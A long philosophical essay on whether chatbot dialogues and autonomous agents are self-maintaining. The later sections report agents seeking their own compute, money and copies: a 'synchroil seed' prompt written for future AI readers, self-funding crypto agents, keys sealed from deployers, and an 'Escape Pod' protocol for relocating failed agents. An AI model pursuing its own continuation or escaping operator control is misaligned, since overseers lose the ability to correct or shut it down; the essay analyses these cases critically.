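*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) connects self-maintenance with action and gives three conditions for being an agent. *Individuality* means the system, not an observer, determines what belongs to it. A gas in a container fails this condition because the container sets its limits. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings. A gliding bird does this with slight wing movements, even though the wind carries it. *Normativity* means the system acts according to its own norms and can therefore fail to meet them. Someone with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors follow no such norm, so they aren't actions. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions.

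Their full definition of an individual is a network of processes in which each one depends on another, enables another, and would run down without the network. The copies in a dialogue don't seem to depend on each other in this way, even though each writes only after a message from the other. In Korpman's monologues, a single copy of Claude kept going without a partner. A copy needs only the next call from the harness, which makes that call regardless of what the copies have written. The harness also determines which messages belong to the conversation and when it stops, much as the container does for the gas.

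An ordinary dialogue between chatbots fails interactional asymmetry because it never adjusts the terms of its interaction with anything outside it. Relying on a data centre for electricity isn't enough to fail the condition, or the gliding bird would fail as well. Barandiaran and colleagues accept, as an extreme case, a system that can only halt an interaction, so an instance of Claude that can end the conversation might meet this condition. But their definition also requires the adjustment to help maintain the system, and ending the conversation does nothing to maintain the loop.

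Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. In their view, a model does not meet the individuality condition because people build and maintain it. It does not meet the normativity condition because its designers set its goals and failing to meet them does not put it at risk of breaking down. They are less definite about asymmetry. They describe a model as rolling downhill from its prompt, but say it can partly escape this by "rewriting the landscape" when its output becomes its input.

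A chatbot loop adds that kind of feedback, so it does somewhat better on asymmetry than a model that answers once. But the loop changes only the part of the landscape made of text.

Barandiaran and Almendros also treat repetitive replies as a sign that a model has no norms of its own. They say a model can often identify its mistakes when asked, but never notices them unprompted. Sonnet's unprompted suggestion to Grok that they stop repeating themselves is a partial counterexample, although pointing out the repetition didn't stop it.

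One could object that these conditions are too strict. The philosopher Luciano Floridi counts a system as an agent if it can do things without outside control, and describes systems like GPT as having agency without intelligence. A chatbot loop could be an agent in this sense. Barandiaran and Almendros find the definition too broad because it doesn't distinguish actions from events. The definition also does little to settle whether a system maintains itself, since a system could act independently without making any of the things it depends on.

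López-Díaz and Gershenson make the opposite objection, that the 2009 definition is too permissive. They group it with accounts that equate agency with stabilising oneself. This seems unfair, because the definition as written doesn't count a thermostat as an individual, since its parts don't run down when someone separates them.

Not being alive doesn't by itself disqualify the loop as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents made of social habits or patterns of brain activity. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the three conditions don't mention life, and considers whether groups and combinations of people and machines could be agents. If the developers count as part of the system, a chatbot loop can repair its prompts and harness, but only because the developers do the repairs.

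### Can anything go wrong for the loop itself?

Runaway loops use up computing time and annoy customers, and one loop between two booksellers put a textbook on sale for $23 million. That price was absurd to people, but it didn't threaten the loop until somebody noticed it. The ratio between the two sellers' prices alternated in the same way at $100 as at $23 million.

For Mossio and Bich, an organism's norms come from the conditions of its existence, because it must behave in certain ways to continue existing. A dialogue in an ordinary harness continues however it behaves, even if it moves from climbing to cookery, shrinks to a single emoji or falls silent. If it leaves a pattern, one might say that the pattern has failed, but the dialogue still continues.

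Hinrichs and colleagues think computation differs decisively from self-maintaining physical systems because it can be paused. Their example of such a system is a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing small grains that can arrange themselves into spirals. The grains repel each other, and only a constant flow of charged particles holds them together. If the flow stops, the spirals fall apart immediately. By contrast, someone can stop a chatbot loop after turn 12, save the transcript and restart it a year later, and the probabilities for turn 13 will be exactly what they would have been without the pause.

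An active living cell must keep replacing its parts or it will die, whereas a chatbot loop's transcript doesn't decay. Even a harness with limited memory deletes old lines only when new ones arrive. This difference matters more than the loop's ability to be paused, because laboratories can also freeze some living cells and revive them years later. Once thawed, those cells must start replacing their parts again.

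A harness could make the loop's continuation depend on what the models write, for example by ending the conversation as soon as two turns are identical. Two copies of GPT-5.2 repeating "Grades are local." would then end their exchange, while copies that kept rephrasing the line could continue. The conversations that lasted would tend to be more varied, but that alone wouldn't show that the models were acting to keep the exchange going. A better test would warn the models in half of the runs that an identical turn would end the conversation, without telling them to avoid it. If they varied their wording more in those runs, they would be adjusting what they wrote to keep the exchange going, though they might be doing so because training had taught them to treat such warnings as instructions.

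## Could the conversation itself be the self-maintaining system?

A chatbot loop looks driven from outside because it makes so few of the things it needs. But the hardware, the weights and the harness could be treated as the conversation's surroundings rather than as parts of the system. On that view, the conversation doesn't need to make a computer to maintain itself, just as a plant doesn't need to make the sun.

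### Messages that lead to messages

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied the biological idea of autopoiesis to society. Salem's *Niklas Luhmann, Observing Systems and Social Critique* quotes Luhmann's view that society consists only of communications, while people's bodies and minds belong to its environment. Each communication arises from earlier ones and makes later ones possible.

Such a system still needs its environment. In a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Extracts from Luhmann*, Luhmann compares it to a brain, which performs only its own operations but relies on a constant supply of blood. By this standard, a dialogue between two copies of GPT-5.2 would only have to produce new communications from earlier ones, while the electricity and the models' weights could come from outside.

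In one way chatbots fit this picture better than people do, because people bring unspoken memories and moods to a conversation. A chatbot starts afresh at every turn from the text it receives, as Pütz and Esposito (2024) point out in *Performance without understanding*.

But not every message is a communication in Luhmann's sense. A communication combines three selections:

- **Information** is what the message is about, chosen from everything it could have been about.
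- **Utterance** is the act of saying it, in this way and at this moment.
- **Understanding** is the receiver's grasp of the difference between the two. It can be a misunderstanding, and the receiver doesn't have to agree.

When one speaker says "Grades are local," the information is that difficulty ratings vary between gyms, and the utterance is the speaker's choice to say so, perhaps for the twentieth time. A receiver who understands can respond to the information by asking which gym is strictest, or to the utterance by asking why the speaker keeps repeating this.

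Ana's out-of-office program can do neither, but language models can write both kinds of reply. Sonnet, for example, commented on the utterances when it pointed out the repetition to Grok. The difficult question is whether such a reply involves understanding or only resembles one that does.

In *Artificial Communication?*, Esposito (2017) extends Luhmann's theory to algorithms, starting from the receiver. If someone waves away a fly and a passer-by takes the wave for a greeting, communication has occurred. The sender's thoughts are not part of the communication, so in principle the sender could be a machine.

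A watch also gives people information, but nobody communicates with a watch. Communication requires *double contingency*, which means that each side could act differently, each chooses partly by considering what the other might do, and both know this. Children who talk to a robotic toy mostly see their own expectations reflected, but a search engine draws on the choices of many other users, so it can surprise someone with a point of view that isn't their own. Esposito calls this "virtual double contingency" and leaves open whether it counts as communication.

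In these examples, a person receives the message. Esposito holds that communication needs participants who think, even though it doesn't consist of their thoughts. On a strict reading, the overnight messages about "eternal transcendence" between Claudius and Seymour Cash became communication only when Anthropic's staff read them. That communication led to the staff's own discussion, not to the agents' next turn.

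*From intelligence to autopoiesis* (Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher, 2025) is more definite, concluding that language models "neither communicate nor think; they compute". In Luhmann's theory, a system that deals in meaning must distinguish itself from its environment and then use that distinction in its own operations, which he calls *re-entry*. Zönnchen and colleagues see no reason to believe that language models do this, although they accept that a person's exchange with a model is communication.

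*When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* (2026) is more favourable to the idea that a conversation between chatbots could maintain itself. It describes an exchange in which ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 interpreted a poem written as a computer program. The program throws an object called "love", nothing catches it, and the program crashes. People passed each model's replies to the other. Gemini defended the crash as an expression of feeling, while ChatGPT attributed it to a missing specification. The two didn't converge, and each began to argue as the representative of its side. The people chose what to pass on and introduced some of the theory themselves, so the exchange is an illustration rather than a test, as the paper notes.

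The paper proposes that an exchange between programs is a plausible candidate for communication if later outputs refer selectively to earlier ones, expectations about the other side stabilize, and each output builds on previous ones but differs from them. It leaves open whether such communication would be autopoietic.

A locked-in loop fails the last of these conditions. Luhmann similarly writes in *Extracts from Luhmann* that the events in a social system must be followed "not by the same events but by others". He also thought that a system designed to produce consensus would soon end. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that agree completely about climbing grades have run out of things to decide, and only the harness keeps them going. Ash and Flux, who were designing a coordination protocol, are a better candidate than any pair stuck repeating one line.

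The biologist Maturana rejected Luhmann's use of autopoiesis on more fundamental grounds. In his view, people produce communications, so a theory that places people in the system's environment removes the producers from the system.

In *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, Mingers explains that the idea is still attractive because organisations keep their identity while their members and structures change, much as a cell does while it replaces its molecules. But in a 2002 article, *Can Social Systems Be Autopoietic?*, Mingers objected that one communication can prompt another but cannot produce it, because someone still has to speak, and that societies have no boundary like a cell's membrane.

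The objection about boundaries is less serious for chatbots because a transcript has definite edges, although the harness sets them, not the conversation. The objection about production applies directly, because a line such as "Grades are local" does nothing until a computer runs the model on it. Luhmann could answer that self-production only requires a system to make new elements from its own earlier ones, not to supply every cause. This is coherent, but it makes autopoiesis much less demanding than it is in biology.

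Luhmann's argument answers the objection that chatbots didn't build their own hardware, but it doesn't show that the escalating loop is self-maintaining. Even in Luhmann's theory, a dialogue needs understanding, which the models may lack, and new events, which a locked-in loop no longer has.

### Two people in a corridor

A second argument starts with individuals and concerns whether their interaction can become autonomous. In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) define an autonomous system much as Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual, as a network of interdependent processes that would run down without the whole. These processes may also need outside conditions. De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that a conversation or a dance can be autonomous in this sense for a few minutes.

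Their best example is an encounter that neither person wants. Two people meet in a narrow corridor, and both step to the same side. Each then steps the other way to get past, which leaves them face to face again, so their attempts to end the encounter prolong it. Being face to face makes another matching step likely, and that step keeps them face to face.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the two are blocking each other, and at each step each person independently changes sides with probability $q$. They remain blocked if both change or both stay:

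$$P(\text{still blocked}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Beyond a certain point, being more eager to get out of the way keeps them there longer. They need two steps on average to get past each other at $q = 0.5$, between five and six at $q = 0.9$, and about 50 at $q = 0.99$.

Two chatbots that can't stop saying goodbye look very similar, because each attempt to finish gives the other something to answer.

In the corridor, one person can end the encounter by standing still and waving the other through. The chatbots can't end theirs this way, because the harness always prompts them for another turn. Their exchange therefore isn't precarious in the way De Jaegher and Di Paolo require.

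The corridor's walls are also an outside condition, but they only limit where people can step, while the harness makes the next turn happen. Instances of Claude Opus 4 usually ended their conversations when they could. If farewells held the participants together the way the corridor encounter does, more of those conversations should have continued even though the instances could leave.

#### What if the participants aren't autonomous?

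De Jaegher and Di Paolo define social interaction as a "regulated coupling between at least two autonomous agents" that becomes autonomous itself without destroying the agents' autonomy. People waiting at a crowded bus stop warm each other, but this isn't a social interaction because they don't regulate the exchange of heat. A dance would also stop being a social interaction if one dancer gave up all autonomy, because the other would be moving them around like a doll.

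Chatbots probably fail the second part, since they don't maintain themselves as individuals. If so, a dialogue between them isn't a social interaction, even if it sounds like one. It would be closer to another of De Jaegher and Di Paolo's examples, two pendulum clocks that synchronize because each slightly shakes the wall they share.

This alone doesn't rule out the first part, since a pattern between two machines could in principle sustain itself without being social. But the definition relies on the agents to regulate their coupling, so removing their autonomy also removes the usual explanation of what sustains the pattern. *Social Autopoiesis?* argues more generally that how autonomous a social system can become depends on how autonomous its components are.

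#### Finding each other by touch

*Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009) shows how an interaction can do something that its participants don't do individually. Pairs of blindfolded people each used a mouse to move an invisible marker along the same virtual line. They felt a pulse on a finger whenever their marker touched their partner's marker, a stationary object, or a lure that copied the partner's movements at a fixed distance. Participants had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

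The pulse felt the same in every case, and the lure moved exactly as the partner did. Yet about 66% of clicks were on the partner, 23% on the lure and 11% on the stationary object.

The participants hadn't learned to tell the partner from the lure by touch. The partner accounted for 52% of all pulses, the lure for 15% and the stationary object for 33%. Dividing each one's share of clicks by its share of pulses gives about 1.3 for the partner, 1.5 for the lure and 0.3 for the object. A touch from the lure was therefore at least as likely to draw a click as a touch from the partner.

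People clicked on their partners more often because they met them more often. When two markers touched, both people felt it and tended to turn back and search, so they met again. When someone touched the lure, the partner felt nothing and moved on. The success came from this two-way search, which you couldn't discover by studying one participant alone.

The experiment supports the claim that interactions need explanations of their own, as the booksellers' prices also illustrated, and this claim should extend to chatbots. The experiment is weaker support for autonomy. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2008) got simple simulated agents to find each other in a version of this task, so two-way search doesn't require participants that maintain themselves.

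A better test for chatbots is to remove the partner's responsiveness. De Jaegher and Di Paolo describe an experiment in which babies interacted with their mothers over live video. The babies became upset when the experimenters replaced the live video with a recording of the mother from earlier in the same session. The recording showed her being just as expressive, but she was no longer responding to the baby.

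Some chatbot patterns, such as the spiritual themes in Claude's monologues, don't need a partner, so they can't belong to an interaction between two participants. Farewells might need one. To test this, an experimenter could send one copy the goodbyes recorded in another conversation and see whether its own farewells continued in the same way. If they did, the corridor would be a poor model for farewells too.

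### A glider and its rules

The third argument comes from the Game of Life, a mathematical game invented by John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are.

Five live cells form a pattern called a glider when three are in a row, one is above the right-hand end, and one is in the next row up, above the middle. After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal. The cells don't move, but the glider does, because each arrangement of live cells switches on the cells required for the next arrangement while others die.

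In *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer uses the glider as a simple model of autopoiesis. He describes the glider as a network of processes that construct one another and maintain their own boundary. The glider does this under rules it didn't make. If the weights and the harness correspond to those rules, a theme in a conversation might maintain itself in the same sense.

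The comparison works best for details that exist only in the transcript, such as the invented colour "synchroil". If it were erased, it would be as unlikely to return as a glider on a cleared grid. Claude's bliss theme fits less well, because the weights already make it likely and it depends much less on its earlier appearances in the transcript.

A glider also has little ability to repair itself. If you delete its top cell, the remaining four settle within three steps into a ring of six cells that doesn't move. Some of Kaplanski's loops recovered from much larger disturbances, so a conversation can sometimes repair itself better than a glider can.

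#### Are weights like laws?

The usual reply is that weights and harnesses are constraints rather than laws like gravity, because a developer can replace a model's weights or rewrite the harness.

But this doesn't separate the theme from the glider, because the Game of Life is also a program whose rules anyone can edit. If the rules are changed so that live cells need exactly three live neighbours to survive, the glider loses its shape at the next step. No pattern on the grid can make that change, just as no turn in an ordinary harness can change the weights, but the person running the computer can do both.

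Whether the weights resemble physical laws therefore depends on what you are studying. If you are studying only how one text leads to another, it is reasonable to treat the weights as fixed, as the map $F$ does. If you are studying a process running in a data centre, the weights are stored numbers that someone had to train, save and load, unlike physical laws, which need no such upkeep. It is then fair to ask who makes and maintains the weights, and the loop never does this itself.

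Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, would probably reject both the glider and the theme. They complain that people often confuse organisational closure with feedback loops and recursive algorithms. In their interpretation, closure means that living beings continuously produce the conditions of their own existence, and no purely algorithmic description can capture this completely. The claim about algorithms is controversial, but the glider argument has a gap even without it. The glider's world contains only patterns, so the glider has to rebuild its own pattern but never has to maintain the computer that runs it.

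### Doesn't everything alive depend on something outside?

It is correct to object that depending on something outside does not by itself make a system merely driven. Every organism depends on things outside it. A plant, for example, maintains itself but makes neither sunlight nor the laws of chemistry. Theories of self-maintenance already allow for such dependence.

It also shows a weakness in the test of whether someone could alter or remove a condition. Sunlight fails that test just as the weights do, since someone can block it by putting the plant in a cupboard. This shows that sunlight isn't a law, but not that a self-maintaining plant must make its own.

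The difference between a supply and the structures that use it matters more. A plant takes in light, water and carbon dioxide, and grows the leaves and enzymes that turn them into sugar. The electricity in a data centre is a supply, like sunlight, so failing to generate it shouldn't count against the loop. The weights are more like the enzymes, because they determine what the electricity is used for.

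Some organisms also borrow structures. A hermit crab lives in a shell that a snail made, but it grows its own muscles, gut and nerves. The chatbot loop borrows much more. It produces its transcript, but nearly everything that generates the next turn comes from outside the loop.

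## Can a loop secure its own computing power or copies?

Two chatbots in an ordinary harness can change only their transcript, but that text can have effects elsewhere if people read it or programs act on it. The chatbots might persuade someone to start another conversation like theirs, earn money for their own computing, or schedule their next run. In each case, the loop would supply something that usually comes from outside it.

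### A prompt for future readers

Claude Sonnet and Grok attempted the first of these in the dialogue where they invented the colour "synchroil". They agreed on a covenant, and Sonnet then wrote a "synchroil seed", a prompt addressed to any AI that came across the transcript. Grok replied "Virus loosed" and wrote its own version, which told the reader to invoke synchroil and take a vow.

The seed had not escaped on its own. The harness delivered it only to the other model, and it became public because aryaj and colleagues published parts of the transcript. They didn't report any other conversation that picked it up. If someone pasted the seed into a new chat and the model there wrote another seed, the loop would have produced an opening message, which a person normally supplies. Until that happens, the loop depends on outside help as much as before, and the seed does less to sustain it than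 heat does to sustain a flame.

### Prompts that people pass on

People seem to have spread prompts of this kind in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes "spiral personas", characters that ChatGPT and other chatbots took on in long conversations with users, and that wrote a lot about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", files that define a specific persona so that a user can recreate it later, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

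The arithmetic of email replies applies here too. If $n$ people try each seed, half of them get a persona, and a fraction $f$ of those post a seed of their own, then each seed leads to

$$R = 0.5\,n f$$

new ones. With 20 people trying each seed, one in ten of the successful users would have to post a new seed to keep the number steady. Lopez estimated only the 0.5, so it isn't known whether seeds could have kept spreading without other causes.

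Some evidence suggests that other causes explain many of the cases. Lopez found almost none before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model involved in most of them. Lopez also thinks the main themes arose independently in most conversations, because users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. This suggests that the themes came from the model's weights, as with the bliss state, which Lopez believes was the same phenomenon.

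Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, so the cases come from people who post about their chatbot and not from those who tried a seed and lost interest. One commenter objected that the post says little about what the users believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being needs help has an ordinary reason to post its messages, and calling the text a parasite hides that reason. Another commenter preferred to explain how the texts spread without referring to the users' beliefs. The first commenter has the better argument, because $f$ is a human decision and you can't predict it without knowing why people make it.

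A lost condition also came back during the episode. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and many people in these communities grieved for it. After users campaigned for its return, OpenAI restored it within days. Conversations with the model had made people want to keep it running. But OpenAI still had the weights and decided whether to restore it, and many of the campaigners had probably never encountered a spiral persona.

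A conversation can produce a seed, an opening message that works in the next conversation, but a person has to post it, another person has to paste it, and a company has to supply the model.

### Truth Terminal

Weights are the hardest condition for a conversation to affect, but one pair of chatbots did help shape another model's weights. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher, ran the "infinite backrooms" dialogues, in which two instances of Claude wrote a mock religion about an old internet shock image. Ayrey then trained a new model, Truth Terminal, partly on these conversations. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that the backrooms material and related writing ran to more than 500 pages. According to Pirate Wires, Ayrey also used personal chats with Claude, and because of a coding error, most of the data consisted of exchanges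 in which Claude had refused a request. The two Claude instances may therefore have influenced the model less than the story suggests.

Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates the bot's launch on X to June 2024. It posted requests for money and its own processor, and in July the investor Marc Andreessen offered $50,000 in Bitcoin. MDZ reports that the bot replied with a wallet address it had made up, so the money would have been lost if Ayrey hadn't created a real wallet and corrected the post. DL News confirms that Ayrey created the wallet and quotes Andreessen as saying the grant went to the bot "and its creator".

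Other people gave the bot its cryptocurrency. Index.vn reports that in October an anonymous user created a coin called GOAT, based on the bot's posts, and sent some to the bot's wallet. Another user encouraged the bot to discuss the coin, it did, and buyers pushed up the price. Other people then sent coins of their own, hoping for a mention. The wallet's contents were eventually worth about $40 million on paper, of which only about $1.5 million was GOAT.

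Ayrey was involved in nearly every step. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey describes choosing between alternative continuations of the bot's text. Daily Dot reports that Ayrey had the log-ins for the bot's X account and had deleted two posts. According to a post quoted by IQ.wiki, Ayrey also managed the wallet and planned to hand it to a trust or similar body.

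Truth Terminal's posts helped bring in money, since people wouldn't have sent it without them, and Ayrey says the bot was persuasive enough to get its maker "to take actions on its behalf". The bot therefore partly earned its resources. But they still reached it through someone else, and it couldn't have recovered a lost wallet or retrained a deleted model.

### Agents that are meant to pay their own way

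*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent economically self-funded when its expected revenue covers its running costs, such as computing and storage. Several projects in 2026 aimed to build such agents. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email in which an agent based on Claude lists what it started with: a server, $4.75 in a crypto wallet, a metered budget for the model, and 24 hours to turn the $4.75 into $10.

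The best-known design is Automaton. Its developer, Sigil Wen, gives its rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains that an Automaton is supposed to sell products and services, and can use any surplus to fund a copy of itself. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that thousands were running and had used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. Neither account gives a figure for income. Wen also bought more servers for the cloud service that runs the agents, so a person supplied the hardware for new copies.

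Other experimenters have published earnings. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent called Saul took over an existing iPhone app for a day. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the log of Tally, an agent trying to make $10,000 in 60 days. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a budget and no task except to keep going. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* describes an experiment in which a developer called Vechen told several models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. One, Gemini 4 Neon, opened a wallet and entered online contests for AIs.

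| Agent | Supplied | Earned | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saul | Computer, unlimited tokens, $350, working app | No new revenue in 24 hours | Bottleneck Labs |
| Tally | Accounts, scheduled sessions, $100 | Nothing by the end of day 2 | Its operator, with a kill switch |
| OpenLife's six agents | Accounts, $600, then $15 a day | $5 in about 12 weeks | The experimenters |
| Vechen's agent | Computer, AI subscription, scheduling software | About $5 in 30 hours | Unclear |

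Two days is too short to judge Tally, though a similar AI-run business mentioned in its log still showed no revenue after about 200 days. In OpenLife, no agent earned enough to keep going before its money ran out, so the experimenters began paying an allowance. The $5, a third of one day's allowance, came from a stranger who bought a book of essays by an agent called sami.

Vechen concluded that the agent no longer needed humans, but it depended on a subscription its owner had paid for and on software Vechen had written. Vechen described the ending this way: "I cut its internet, its Google Cloud", and the site where it earned money, "and none of it worked". OhmyNews takes this to mean that the agent stopped. It could also mean that the cuts failed to stop the agent, which may have found replacements for what it had lost. Only Vechen's own description of the run is available, and it isn't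 clear enough to show which reading is right.

The largest trial is iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026 and had more than 81,000 active agents by late September, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). Its agents pay for computing with tokens. The founder, Kaixin Tang, said in a statement reposted by Smith (2026) that 1,000 tokens buy roughly $1 of computing and that agents spend an average of 230 tokens a day. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, which last about 13 to 43 days at that rate. An agent that runs out goes into "Deep Rest" until someone adds more tokens.

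Many agents responded by emailing strangers and offering to work for pay. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists offers to fact-check an article for $20 and to explain what an AI agent is, and says a common subject of the emails was that the agents weren't making any money.

At least one agent has earned its own money. According to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, an agent called Pip emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin, who posted the message on X. One reader then gave Pip a $20 job, and another paid it $50 to describe what being an AI agent is like. At Tang's exchange rate, $70 covers about 300 days of average spending, so Pip may have met the definition of self-funded for a while.

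That depends on a subsidised price, though, as Tang says the company covers much of the cost. It also depended on the novelty of being an agent, which 80,000 agents can't all sell. According to Inc. Russia's retelling of a report in *Nature*, Tang estimates that users buy about 80% of the tokens. On that estimate, the agents' own work pays for a fifth at most.

An agent that looks for work when its balance falls is closer to Bickhard's bacterium than to a candle flame. OpenLife's agents, for example, gave up mass posting when it brought no response and tried more distinctive writing. A runaway conversation can also harm agents that have a budget, because every turn uses up money they need. Masumori and colleagues mention that messages between their agents could form self-reinforcing loops.

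But Masumori and colleagues had encouraged the agents to value their survival. They replaced the software's default prompt, which told agents not to pursue self-preservation, with one that called them artificial life. Self-directed activity rose steeply afterward, but the researchers had made other changes too, so they can't say how much of the rise came from the prompt.

Some agents also make successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, where agents with their own wallets launch cryptocurrencies to cover their costs and create new agents, only some of which survive. It also describes secure hardware that can seal an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed the agent can't extract them. This would keep that person from spending the agent's money, but whoever runs the hardware could still unplug the machine.

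### Setting the next run

In an ordinary chatbot loop the harness starts every turn, but an agent that can edit its own schedule can take over part of that job:

1. A clock program on the computer starts a run.
2. The harness puts the agent's saved notes into an otherwise empty context.
3. The agent works, revises its notes and sets the time of the next run.
4. The model stops, and nothing happens until that time comes.

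Each run then produces both the trigger and the memory for the next. Many agents produce only the memory. Tally keeps only its text files between sessions, but the sessions follow a schedule. Pedersen's *The King and the Wizard* describes a popular method in which a fresh agent picks up the previous one's work from disk whenever the context fills, while a short script written by a person keeps restarting the process. Agents can also find a memory that nobody gave them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents using an abandoned wiki as a message board.

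OpenLife's agents came to control both how often they woke and what their identity files said. At first the harness woke them every five minutes, and one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up overnight and going back to sleep. The experimenters lengthened the interval, and the agent then named itself sami and began its identity file with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". Later the experimenters let the agents set the interval themselves.

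How much this matters depends on the kind of schedule. If it repeats, the runs continue even when the agent changes nothing, much as a harness keeps prompting for turns. If each run has to book the next one, as a flame has to vaporise more wax to keep burning, the runs stop when the agent forgets to book one. In that case the notes and the booking also depend on each other, because the agent reads in the notes that it should book a run, and the booked run updates the notes. Under Montévil and Mossio's idea, this makes the pair a better candidate for closure than two sets of chat lines, though the timing condition is still a problem. Masumori and colleagues claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis" for OpenLife.

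Such an agent looks for its supply and also makes some of the structures that guide it, so it is less like a flame than anything else here. It is still very unlike a cell, because it is bad at repair. If someone deletes the booking between runs, no part of the agent is active to notice; Tally's log includes the line "a dead session can't say it's dead". If someone deletes the notes, the next run can write new ones but cannot know what the old ones contained unless there is a copy.

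Other agents could repair a failed one. OpenLife's agents designed an "Escape Pod" protocol: once the group agrees that a member's computer has failed, an encrypted copy of that member may move to another computer. Masumori and colleagues don't report that any copy has moved. An experimenter could test the protocol by shutting down one agent's computer without warning and leaving the others enough money to rent a replacement. If they restored the missing agent without human help, the group would have repaired one of its own parts, though it would still depend on someone else for the model.
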